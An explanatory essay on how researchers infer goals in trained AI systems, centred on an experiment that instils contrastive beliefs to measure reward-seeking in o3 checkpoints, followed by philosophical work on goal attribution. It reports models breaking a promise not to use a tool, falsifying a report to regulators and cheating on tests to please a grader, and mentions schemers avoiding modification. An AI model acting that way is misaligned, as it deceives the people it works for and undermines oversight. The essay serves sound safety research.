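The researchers trained the models on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that took the desired belief for granted. They did not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt because models may disbelieve such statements or treat them as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers wrote roughly 4,600 documents for each preference, covering only what people or graders wanted, not how AI models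 behaved, so that the models had no behaviour to imitate.

Most of the preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They were attributed to the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional European Union law. The law served as a control because it should have little influence on how a model writes code.

Instilling one belief at a time did not work. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes might similarly conclude that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave each model two opposing beliefs. In one copy, the grader G preferred a style f and another party D preferred its opposite. In a second copy,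 they swapped the preferences. If R is the share of answers that use style f, the grader's influence is

gap = logit R(G wants f, D doesn't) − logit R(D wants f, G doesn't)

where logit R means ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds prevents the gap from shrinking merely because a style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three copies. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader. Its training may not have fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

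A further check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training raised the grader's average influence on one style from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that Kimi K2.5 had picked up cheating less strongly. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so these results suggest that training a model to cheat on tests in one way can strengthen a more general tendency to please the grader.

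Højmark and colleagues then used four checkpoints of o3, copies saved at different stages of a single training run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, making 144 in all. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence over each of the other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

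That contrast makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since this should have widened all the gaps. However, the growth was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some of the more realistic coding tasks.

### Breaking a promise for the grader

The researchers repeated the experiment with honesty, which matters more to people than quotation marks. In the test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then finds that it can't complete its coding task without the tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

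| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. Changing the grader's preference roughly doubles the odds that the early checkpoint breaks its promise and multiplies the odds for the late checkpoint by nearly 70. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to regulators.

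The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before it trained on any of the documents, and training on those that said the grader rewarded completion left that rate almost unchanged. It became much more honest after training on documents that said the grader rewarded honesty but OpenAI's leadership preferred completion. Someone who saw only this second result might conclude that the model valued keeping its word.

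These findings come mostly from short tasks and from intermediate checkpoints of one training run, rather than the o3 that OpenAI released. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers didn't broadly compare the models' behaviour on unrelated prompts before and after. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than transcripts in which a model mentions its grader, because it shows that changing the belief changes the behaviour.

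### Is "do what the grader rewards" a rule or a goal?

The results fit the rule "do what the grader rewards". Unlike "stay level with the opponent's paddle", this rule doesn't specify a particular movement or stimulus. The late checkpoint changed its quotation marks in one case and kept a promise in another, and these acts have little in common except that the model believed the grader would reward them. Bennett's unity condition requires this kind of variety, so there is a reasonable case for attributing a goal to the model in the behavioural sense.

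The case is incomplete because the model faced no obstacle to getting its reward. The documents stated which option the grader preferred, and the model could choose it immediately. It might follow the grader's preferences because it treats the grader as an authority, rather than because it wants reward. An experimenter could test these explanations by teaching a model that the grader is meant to reward single quotation marks but that a known fault makes it give higher scores for double ones. A deferential model should use single quotation marks, while a model that wants the score should use double ones.

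Even if the model wanted the score, it might want it only as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking either way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, mentions avoiding modification and gaining future influence as possible further aims. A schemer would therefore count as a reward-seeker, as it did in the calculation with four patterns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a classic reward-seeker, which wants high reward in the current episode, is only one of several similar and comparably plausible kinds of AI, and that these kinds pose different risks.

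Some evidence comes from inside a network. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used probes on its model Claude Fable 5 and found that the model distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit for reward. This distinction grew during training. When the researchers altered the activations to work against the model's representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

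This intervention leaves the same ambiguity as the edits to the mouse's cheese channels. A network may use information about its grader to work out what the task requires. Disrupting that information would then lower its score whether or not it was aiming for a high one.

### Varied training

Narrow dispositions seem likely in Turner's example partly because the agent does only one job. Developers now train language models on many kinds of task, and a habit that helps with one may be useless in another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours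 strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still come to dominate if training is varied enough.

We can see why with invented numbers. Suppose a developer can run 100 rounds of training, and each round in which a pattern succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.1. A reward-seeking pattern starts with a thousandth of the weight of a heuristic that suits one environment. If all 100 rounds take place in that environment, both weights grow about 13,800-fold, and the reward-seeking pattern still has a thousandth of the heuristic's weight.

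Now suppose the developer divides the rounds equally among ten environments, each with its own heuristic. Each heuristic gets only ten rounds and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking works in all ten environments, so it still grows 13,800-fold and ends up with about five times the weight of any one heuristic.

This assumes that what the model learns about pleasing graders in one environment carries over completely to the others. If the other nine environments contributed half as much, reward-seeking would grow about 190-fold, and each heuristic would still outweigh it by nearly 14 to 1. If nothing carried over, varied training would give reward-seeking no advantage.

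"Work out what the user wants and do it" is as general a strategy as reward-seeking, so training on a variety of tasks does not by itself favour either. Turner made a similar point in 2022, when he allowed that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward but noted that it would equally reinforce doing the rewarded activities. Reward-seeking has an advantage only in tasks where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. Adding many new kinds of task with unreliable graders could therefore be worse than adding the same number with careful graders.

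The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction, because it followed a single run over time and didn't compare runs with different amounts of task variety. A direct test would train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one on a few kinds of task and the other on many, then apply the contrastive documents to both.

### How far alignment training carries over

If training easily produced general motives, we might expect training in good behaviour to generalise widely too. The evidence that it does is mixed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These observations are closer to Turner's picture of many dispositions, each tied to particular contexts, than to a single motive that governs everything.

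In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked much better, reducing its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

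The selection model plausibly explains the difference. Training on cases that resemble the test rewards any pattern that gives the right answer in those cases, including "when a story looks like this, refuse". That pattern doesn't help a model advise a stranger about an unfamiliar problem. Good advice is more likely to come from patterns of weighing reasons, which can also operate when the model makes its own decisions.

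OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, then evaluated them on more than 50 separate benchmarks. The models did better on over 80 per cent of these than models given the same amount of training without the focus on beneficial traits. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce general tendencies rather than narrow habits, and these tendencies need not be harmful.

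But such tests can't distinguish good motives from reward-seeking, whether a model passes or fails. If a reward-seeker learned from alignment training that graders value honesty, it would be honest wherever it suspected grading, and might do well on dozens of benchmarks. If it thought graders valued honesty only in certain kinds of story, it would be honest only in those stories, and researchers might mistake its general motive of seeking reward for a narrow disposition.

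Researchers could also use the contrastive documents on a model that had learned to give ethical advice, teaching one copy that its grader rewards completing tasks at any cost and another that its grader rewards honesty. If both copies kept their promises about equally often, the original training would have produced a disposition that doesn't depend on the grader. If only the second copy kept them, the original training would mainly have taught the model what graders reward.

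## How far behaviour can identify a goal

To infer from the o3 experiment that the models preferred to please the grader, the researchers had to assume that the models would act sensibly on their beliefs. Anyone who infers a goal from behaviour needs an assumption of this kind, because without one the same behaviour fits any goal.

### One policy, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, bias and irrationality. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

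Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and always presses A. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | Press the button with the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational agent | Press the button with the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Bare rule | Press A, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The same construction works for any policy, however complicated, if we give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. Every reward function is also compatible with every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward.

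Simplicity does little to separate the three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Turning the rational agent into the anti-rational one adds only two minus signs to the program. A short program can also build all three explanations from the policy, so none of them is much longer than the shortest explanation possible.

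They argue less formally that a realistic account of a person would be longer, because it has to specify which habits are biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for goods. The behaviour shows the size of the effect, but not whether to count it as a mistake or a preference.

A critic objected that the realistic account might be the shortest way to generate the policy, and the artificial ones would then be no shorter. The critic added that a similar argument would stop physicists from using simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. The objection is fair to the informal part of the argument. But as Armstrong replied, even if the realistic account is the shortest, its mirror image with both signs reversed is about as short.

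The result is less damaging to research on trained agents than it may seem. It assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the three explanations agree in all of them. "Go east" and "head for the charger" are different policies, so a test can separate them by using a situation where they differ. No test can separate "seeks the charger" from "hates the charger and always picks the worst action", because the two make identical predictions. That difference matters mainly to someone who wants to give the agent what it wants, or to predict what it would do if it became more competent.

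Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. Because training selected for success, we have some reason to assume that a trained agent is competent, at least in situations like those it trained on.

### A score for goal-directedness

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* builds in an assumption of this kind. It supposes that an agent serves a goal to some degree and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies have the form

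π_β(d|s) = e^(βU(d,s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′,s))

where U(d,s) is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. With β at zero, the policy chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness is then

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d|s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average covers what the agent actually does. The score tells us how much better the goal predicts the agent's actions than guessing would. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.

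Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse takes the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is the one that predicts exactly this rate, which is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. The score is

0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37

A mouse that always succeeded would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19.

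Now consider a mouse that ignores the cheese and turns left 90 per cent of the time. Its score depends on where the experimenter puts the cheese:

| Trials with cheese on the left | Mouse that follows the cheese | Mouse that usually turns left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the cheese is always on the left, the two mice behave identically, so they must get the same score. The measure compares the goal only with guessing, whereas *Agents and Devices* compares it with rules, so a high score here is not evidence against the rule "usually turn left". Varying the cheese's position makes the two mice behave differently.

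When the cheese is always on the right, the left-turning mouse usually misses it, and a negative β predicts this well. The measure therefore gives reliably avoiding an outcome the same score as reliably seeking it. Its designers note that putting a minus sign on the score when performance is worse than random would fix this, and the mouse would then score −0.37.

The score also depends on what we measure. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative. If we fail to measure the outcome an agent is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low.

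### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard challenge this definition with three thought experiments. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other way of getting cheese. If a stone replaces the mouse, its best behaviour is the same as its random behaviour because it cannot move. And if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, we can't distinguish a mouse that seeks the black hole from one that moves at random. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

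However, the formula gives a score of zero in all three cases. When no action affects the utility, π_β is uniform for every β, so the goal predicts no better than guessing. The stone has only one available action, so both logarithms are zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard anticipate part of this reply. They point out that zero is also the highest possible score in a maze without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards cheese. But this matters only if we read the score as a fraction of the maximum. If we read it as a measure of evidence, zero means that watching the mouse in this maze tells us nothing about whether it wants cheese. Even a hungry mouse would score zero there, so we would need to test the mouse somewhere else to find out.

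The black hole raises a difficulty because the answer depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we record only whether the mouse falls in, it scores zero. If we also record which side it falls in from, a mouse that always goes left scores the full 0.69.

It is hard to tell from behaviour how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. An experimenter can test some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but other possibilities always remain.

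*Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes an experiment in which an observer could infer a narrower goal than the true one. In a small grid world, the experimenters enlarged the rewarded region and scored the goal-directedness of policies that were optimal for each version. As the region grew, the score for the true reward fell because it became easier to succeed by luck. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The policies always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, as if those were the only ones rewarded.

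We often don't need to know exactly which goal an agent has. Whether a mouse wants cheddar in particular or cheese in general, for example, we would expect it to go to a piece of cheddar. We need to distinguish between possible goals only when they would lead to different behaviour in situations we care about.

Other agents make it even harder to identify a goal from behaviour. If two mice are competing and one turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to handle such cases grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

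### Can probes do better?

Probes have a similar problem, because someone has to choose examples of goal-directed systems to train them on. Xu and Rivera trained some copies of the language model Llama 2 on every token (a word or piece of a word) in worked maths problems, and others on only one random token per problem. They considered the second kind of training more likely to produce goal-directedness because it resembles occasional reward. A classifier trained on the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds, even for models trained on a different set of maths problems. This shows that the kind of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the trace is a goal.

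Rajcic and Søgaard give two general reasons to doubt such probes. Different networks may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be seeking cheese without representing it as cheese.

To illustrate the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to try to identify the task from the weights. The classifier did no better than chance. But we can infer little from this about the probes in the Sokoban study, which read the activations of one network. Two networks can compute the same thing with their units in a different order, which makes raw weights much harder to compare. An experimenter could test the mouse by offering it a yellow rubber block. If it goes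 to the block as readily as to cheese, "seeks yellow things" is the better description.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if researchers make the assumptions behind them clear.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for agents that behave as if they have a causal model of the world. The proof assumes that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, that the agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most utility, and that the observer can see that utility.

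In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. In training, 40 per cent of patients naturally have a certain level of blood pressure. All of these patients recover on A, and half recover on B. The developers then use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

For the 40 per cent, the observer knows what the system's model predicts. For everyone else, nobody has seen what happens when a drug changes their blood pressure, so the model could predict any outcome. It could therefore predict that anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients recover on A, and from 20 to 80 per cent on B. These ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. For example, one model that fits all the training data predicts recovery rates of 80 per cent on A and 20 per cent on B,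 while another predicts 40 per cent on A and 80 per cent on B.

If z is the new blood pressure and the system knows nothing else about the patient, the theorem states that we can rule out B exactly when

P_A(z and recovers) > P_B(z and recovers) + 1 − P_B(z)

The left side is the lowest recovery rate the system could expect from A, and the right side is the highest it could expect from B. If the blood pressure is equally common under both treatments, the condition becomes

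P(z) > 1 / (1 + r_A − r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the recovery rates among patients who naturally have it. With rates of 100 and 50 per cent, more than two-thirds of the training patients would need to have that blood pressure. If half or fewer have it, we can never rule out either treatment, however large the difference in recovery rates.

If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision by the agent. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities.

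The assumption that the observer can see the agent's utility is the least realistic for a trained network, which may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied success. Bellot and colleagues show that predictions are still possible if we know how closely what the agent pursues is related to success. In the original example, the system might expect A to do up to 40 percentage points worse than B. If it pursues its own measure of recovery, and we know only that this agrees with at least 90 per cent of actual recoveries, the limit rises to 64 points. If we know nothing about the relationship, the limit is 100 points, so no difference is ruled out.

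These are limits on what an observer can guarantee. An observer who considers some world models more plausible than others may still predict well, but must justify that judgement with something other than the agent's past behaviour.

### Expectations that training does not record

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves a related result for agents that learn a value for each action, meaning the total reward they expect to follow it: when several policies are equally good, no general method can recover the intended outcomes from the learned values after training. In the paper's example, an agent goes up or down, then chooses between two options. These give rewards of 2 and 1 after going up, and 1 and 2 after going down. The starting position is worth 2 by either route, so we cannot tell from this value which route the agent expects to take.

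Running the agent would show what it does now, which may differ from what it learned to expect. The proof also covers only the learned values, so it doesn't rule out finding a plan elsewhere in a network, as researchers did in the Sokoban player.

Yau and colleagues suggest recording the missing information during training. Each time the algorithm updates a value, it also updates a "belief map" of how often the agent expects to reach each later state. They examined a blackjack agent that had trained on a small, fixed set of experiences and stopped taking cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the risk of going over 21. Without the map, an observer might have thought the agent preferred small totals.

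### When incompetence hides a goal

A wasp that flies into a trap of sugar water and can't get out presents the same difficulty. If we assume that the wasp is good at getting what it wants, "it wants to be in the trap" explains where it ends up better than "it wants sugar". Similarly, a weak chess player who loses most games may look like someone trying to lose. We avoid these conclusions by adding limits on what the agent knows and can work out, such as that the wasp doesn't understand traps. (The Pong agent that may misjudge where the ball is could need the same kind of allowance.)

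But if we can choose these limits freely, we can make almost any goal fit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured the agent's abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the agent's abilities − random score)

A result of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, even if these are poor.

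In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. To find out how accurately the model can measure, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors as large as the model's and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers averaged 17 and the model's averaged 16, the model would score 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17.

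Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the ranking reflects something fairly stable about each model.

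A low score could still have several causes. The researchers found that the length of the larger task did not explain the drop in performance. But developers may have trained the models to be brief, in which case a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal. If a model also makes little effort on the simple task, the method will underestimate its abilities and so overestimate its goal-directedness.

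The correction also doesn't distinguish a goal from a rule. A program that measures every block ten times and stacks the two with the highest averages would score about 1. To test for a goal, an experimenter would have to change the circumstances, for example by making one block much harder to measure than the others, and see whether the model measures it more often.

### The useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

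The share of the agent's moves that were optimal fell from 100 per cent in grids without obstacles to 67 per cent in mazes. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against simple rules such as "prefer moving right", because such a rule would help in one version of a grid and hurt in its mirror image.

The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. But only about 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance.

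A further test gives clearer evidence that the key attracted the model. Each grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grids without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually help in games. If so, "it wants to reach the goal square" predicts most of its moves, but we need a separate disposition to explain the detours. An experimenter could test this by replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that also opens doors. If the detours stopped, the association with keys would be the likely cause.

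### What the probes added

Arghal and colleagues used probes to test whether the model's wrong moves showed a lack of goal-directedness or a poor grasp of the grid. They trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before the model began its written reasoning. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls.

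They then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed grid. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map, which would make these moves mistakes like the wasp's.

However, the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the real grid, so errors in the reconstruction may come from the probe rather than the model. Such errors would make some wrong moves look right by coincidence. To judge the 58 per cent figure, we would need to estimate how often this happens, for example by comparing the model's wrong moves with maps containing random errors of the same size.

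The activations also changed as the model reasoned. Once it had finished reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstructed grid fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while a second probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. The model seems to shift from representing the grid to representing what it is about to do.

Interventions have not yet shown that the model uses the map that the probe decodes. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the model or the goal was in a different place. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs its move. The information that guides its moves may be spread over many layers, or the model may rely on a different representation from the one the probe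 found.

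## Whether a goal attribution can be true of a complex network

A goal can predict most of what a network does even when researchers find nothing inside the network that corresponds to it. Some people then doubt that the network really has the goal. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system has a goal only if something inside it plays the role of that goal.
2. In large networks, researchers have found no such part, or only scattered parts that work in some contexts and not in others.
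3. Saying that a large network has a goal is therefore, at most, a convenient way to summarise its behaviour.

A network's complexity can also be a reason to attribute a goal to it. If nobody can follow how millions of weights produce a result, but a goal stated in a few words predicts it, the goal may be the best explanation available.

### Millions of weights or a few words

AlphaGo's policy network, which Orseau and colleagues use as their example, has just under four million weights. Writing them down at 32 bits each takes about 124 million bits, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" fits on one line. A fair comparison of the two descriptions must also account for how well each predicts the network's moves.

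Suppose a typical position allows 200 moves, and knowing that the network's goal is to win narrows them to ten. Identifying one of 200 equally likely moves takes log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6, and identifying one of ten takes about 3.3, so knowing the goal saves 4.3 bits per move. The weights predict the network's preferred move exactly, which saves the other 3.3 bits, but this extra saving offsets the length of the weights only after about 37 million moves. At 100 moves per game, that is more than 370,000 games.

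This comparison overstates how much the goal alone predicts, because an observer who plays Go badly couldn't tell which ten moves to expect. An observer can use "it wants to win" to predict moves only with some skill at Go, and that skill is hard to write down.

A network's complexity is not evidence for or against attributing a goal to it. Before training, the same network has just as many weights, set at random, and "it wants to win" predicts its moves no better than guessing. The reason to attribute the goal to the trained network is that it predicts what the network does. A complete mechanical description wouldn't make that attribution false, just as finding local rules inside the Sokoban network didn't show that it wasn't planning.

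### Real patterns

Sceptics can accept that a goal is an efficient summary but deny that it is anything more. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that an efficient summary may describe something real. On his account, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind*, emphasises that such patterns exist objectively, because how far data can be compressed is a mathematical fact.

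Dennett illustrated the idea with pictures of black and white bars that contained varying amounts of random error. Suppose such a picture has 900 dots, so listing them takes 900 bits. If a share p of the dots have the wrong colour, we can describe the bars and then correct the errors. The corrections take about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

bits. That is 73 bits if 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 if 10 per cent are, and 730 if 25 per cent are. If half are wrong, the corrections take all 900 bits and the pattern has gone.

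A goal attribution can be true of an agent that makes mistakes. When a language model makes detours for useless keys, one observer might treat the detours as errors, while another might add an attraction to keys to the model's goals and have fewer errors to explain. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of two such descriptions is right. This partly supports Rajcic and Søgaard's view that goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder, because observers choose which pattern to use. However, how well a pattern predicts the model's behaviour does not depend on the observer.

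Dennett gives an example that uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict the state of every cell by applying the rule repeatedly, or could predict the next chess move far more quickly by asking what a good player would do. The chess prediction may be wrong, because the computer may play a bad move, but an observer who never noticed the chess would have missed a real pattern.

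If Dennett is right, a convenient summary can also be true, which makes the sceptics' conclusion much weaker. But his account applies equally to rules. "Stay level with the opponent's paddle" also describes a real pattern, and in Pong it predicts more of the agent's behaviour than the goal does.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Interpretationists apply a similar idea to minds, so they reject the premise that a goal needs a matching internal part. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, without requiring any particular neuron to correspond to a belief. Interpretationists can compare beliefs and desires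 to tectonic plates, which geologists accept because their best theory of earthquakes and mountains needs them.

The view is harder to apply to language models than to animals. According to Smith and colleagues, knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often lets us predict the third. We are fairly sure what animals want, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. If a hungry dog scratches at a cupboard, we can infer that it believes there is food inside.

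We are usually unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. Suppose a chatbot praises a bad business plan. Three explanations predict this praise. The chatbot may want to be accurate and believe the plan is good, it may recognise the flaws and want to please the user, or it may be playing the part of a supportive friend.

We can sometimes catch people lying because they act against what they have said. A chatbot only produces text, so when it gives two contradictory answers, there is no separate action to show what it really believes. Smith and colleagues expect better evidence from agents that write software or use other tools. Mythos 5, for example, gave answers about right and wrong that researchers could compare with its attacks.

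A language model's beliefs also depend heavily on context. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it tended to stick to that identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen, or to be some far-fetched character, didn't have the same effect. The researchers suspect that the plausible prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its false statements would be honest mistakes.

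### Predicting decisions from one belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) reduced this uncertainty by telling models what was at stake. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, a model judged whether a patient had kidney disease and should be tested for it. In another, it judged whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two experimental conditions would produce the higher average result.

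Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision, often with stated costs or betting odds. The researchers used a model's answers to some of the prompts to estimate a single number z, its degree of belief, then used z to predict its other answers. For decisions with stated stakes, they used

log-odds of acting = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

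where logit again stands for log-odds and τ is the probability above which acting is worthwhile. A bet at 2:1 odds, for instance, is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one-third. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 0.6 and α is zero. It should then take the bet 75 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 96 per cent if β is 3. A larger β means that its choices switch more sharply at the threshold.

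For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They remained accurate for a new way of stating the stakes or a new subject area. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the researchers restated the same stakes as a bet.

This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict their decisions. It is weaker evidence about goals, because the prompts supplied the stakes and each decision took only one step. To test a goal in the same way, an experimenter would let the model choose its own goals over a long task, infer those goals from part of its behaviour, and use them to predict the rest.

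The study is also relevant to the sceptics' complaint that what researchers find inside networks depends on the context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then repeatedly asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. This is unsurprising to interpretationists who attribute beliefs and desires to each conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Two conversations can lead the same model to different beliefs, just as two people with the same education can believe different things. But answers from one conversation usually helped to predict those from another, so some of the beliefs seem to belong to the model.

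### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that challenges any view that attributes goals from behaviour alone. The machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length, and it answers each message by looking up the conversation so far and printing the stored reply. Its behaviour could match that of an intelligent person, so a strict interpretationist would have to attribute the same beliefs and goals to it. But the machine only looks up replies, and most people find it hard to accept that it wants anything.

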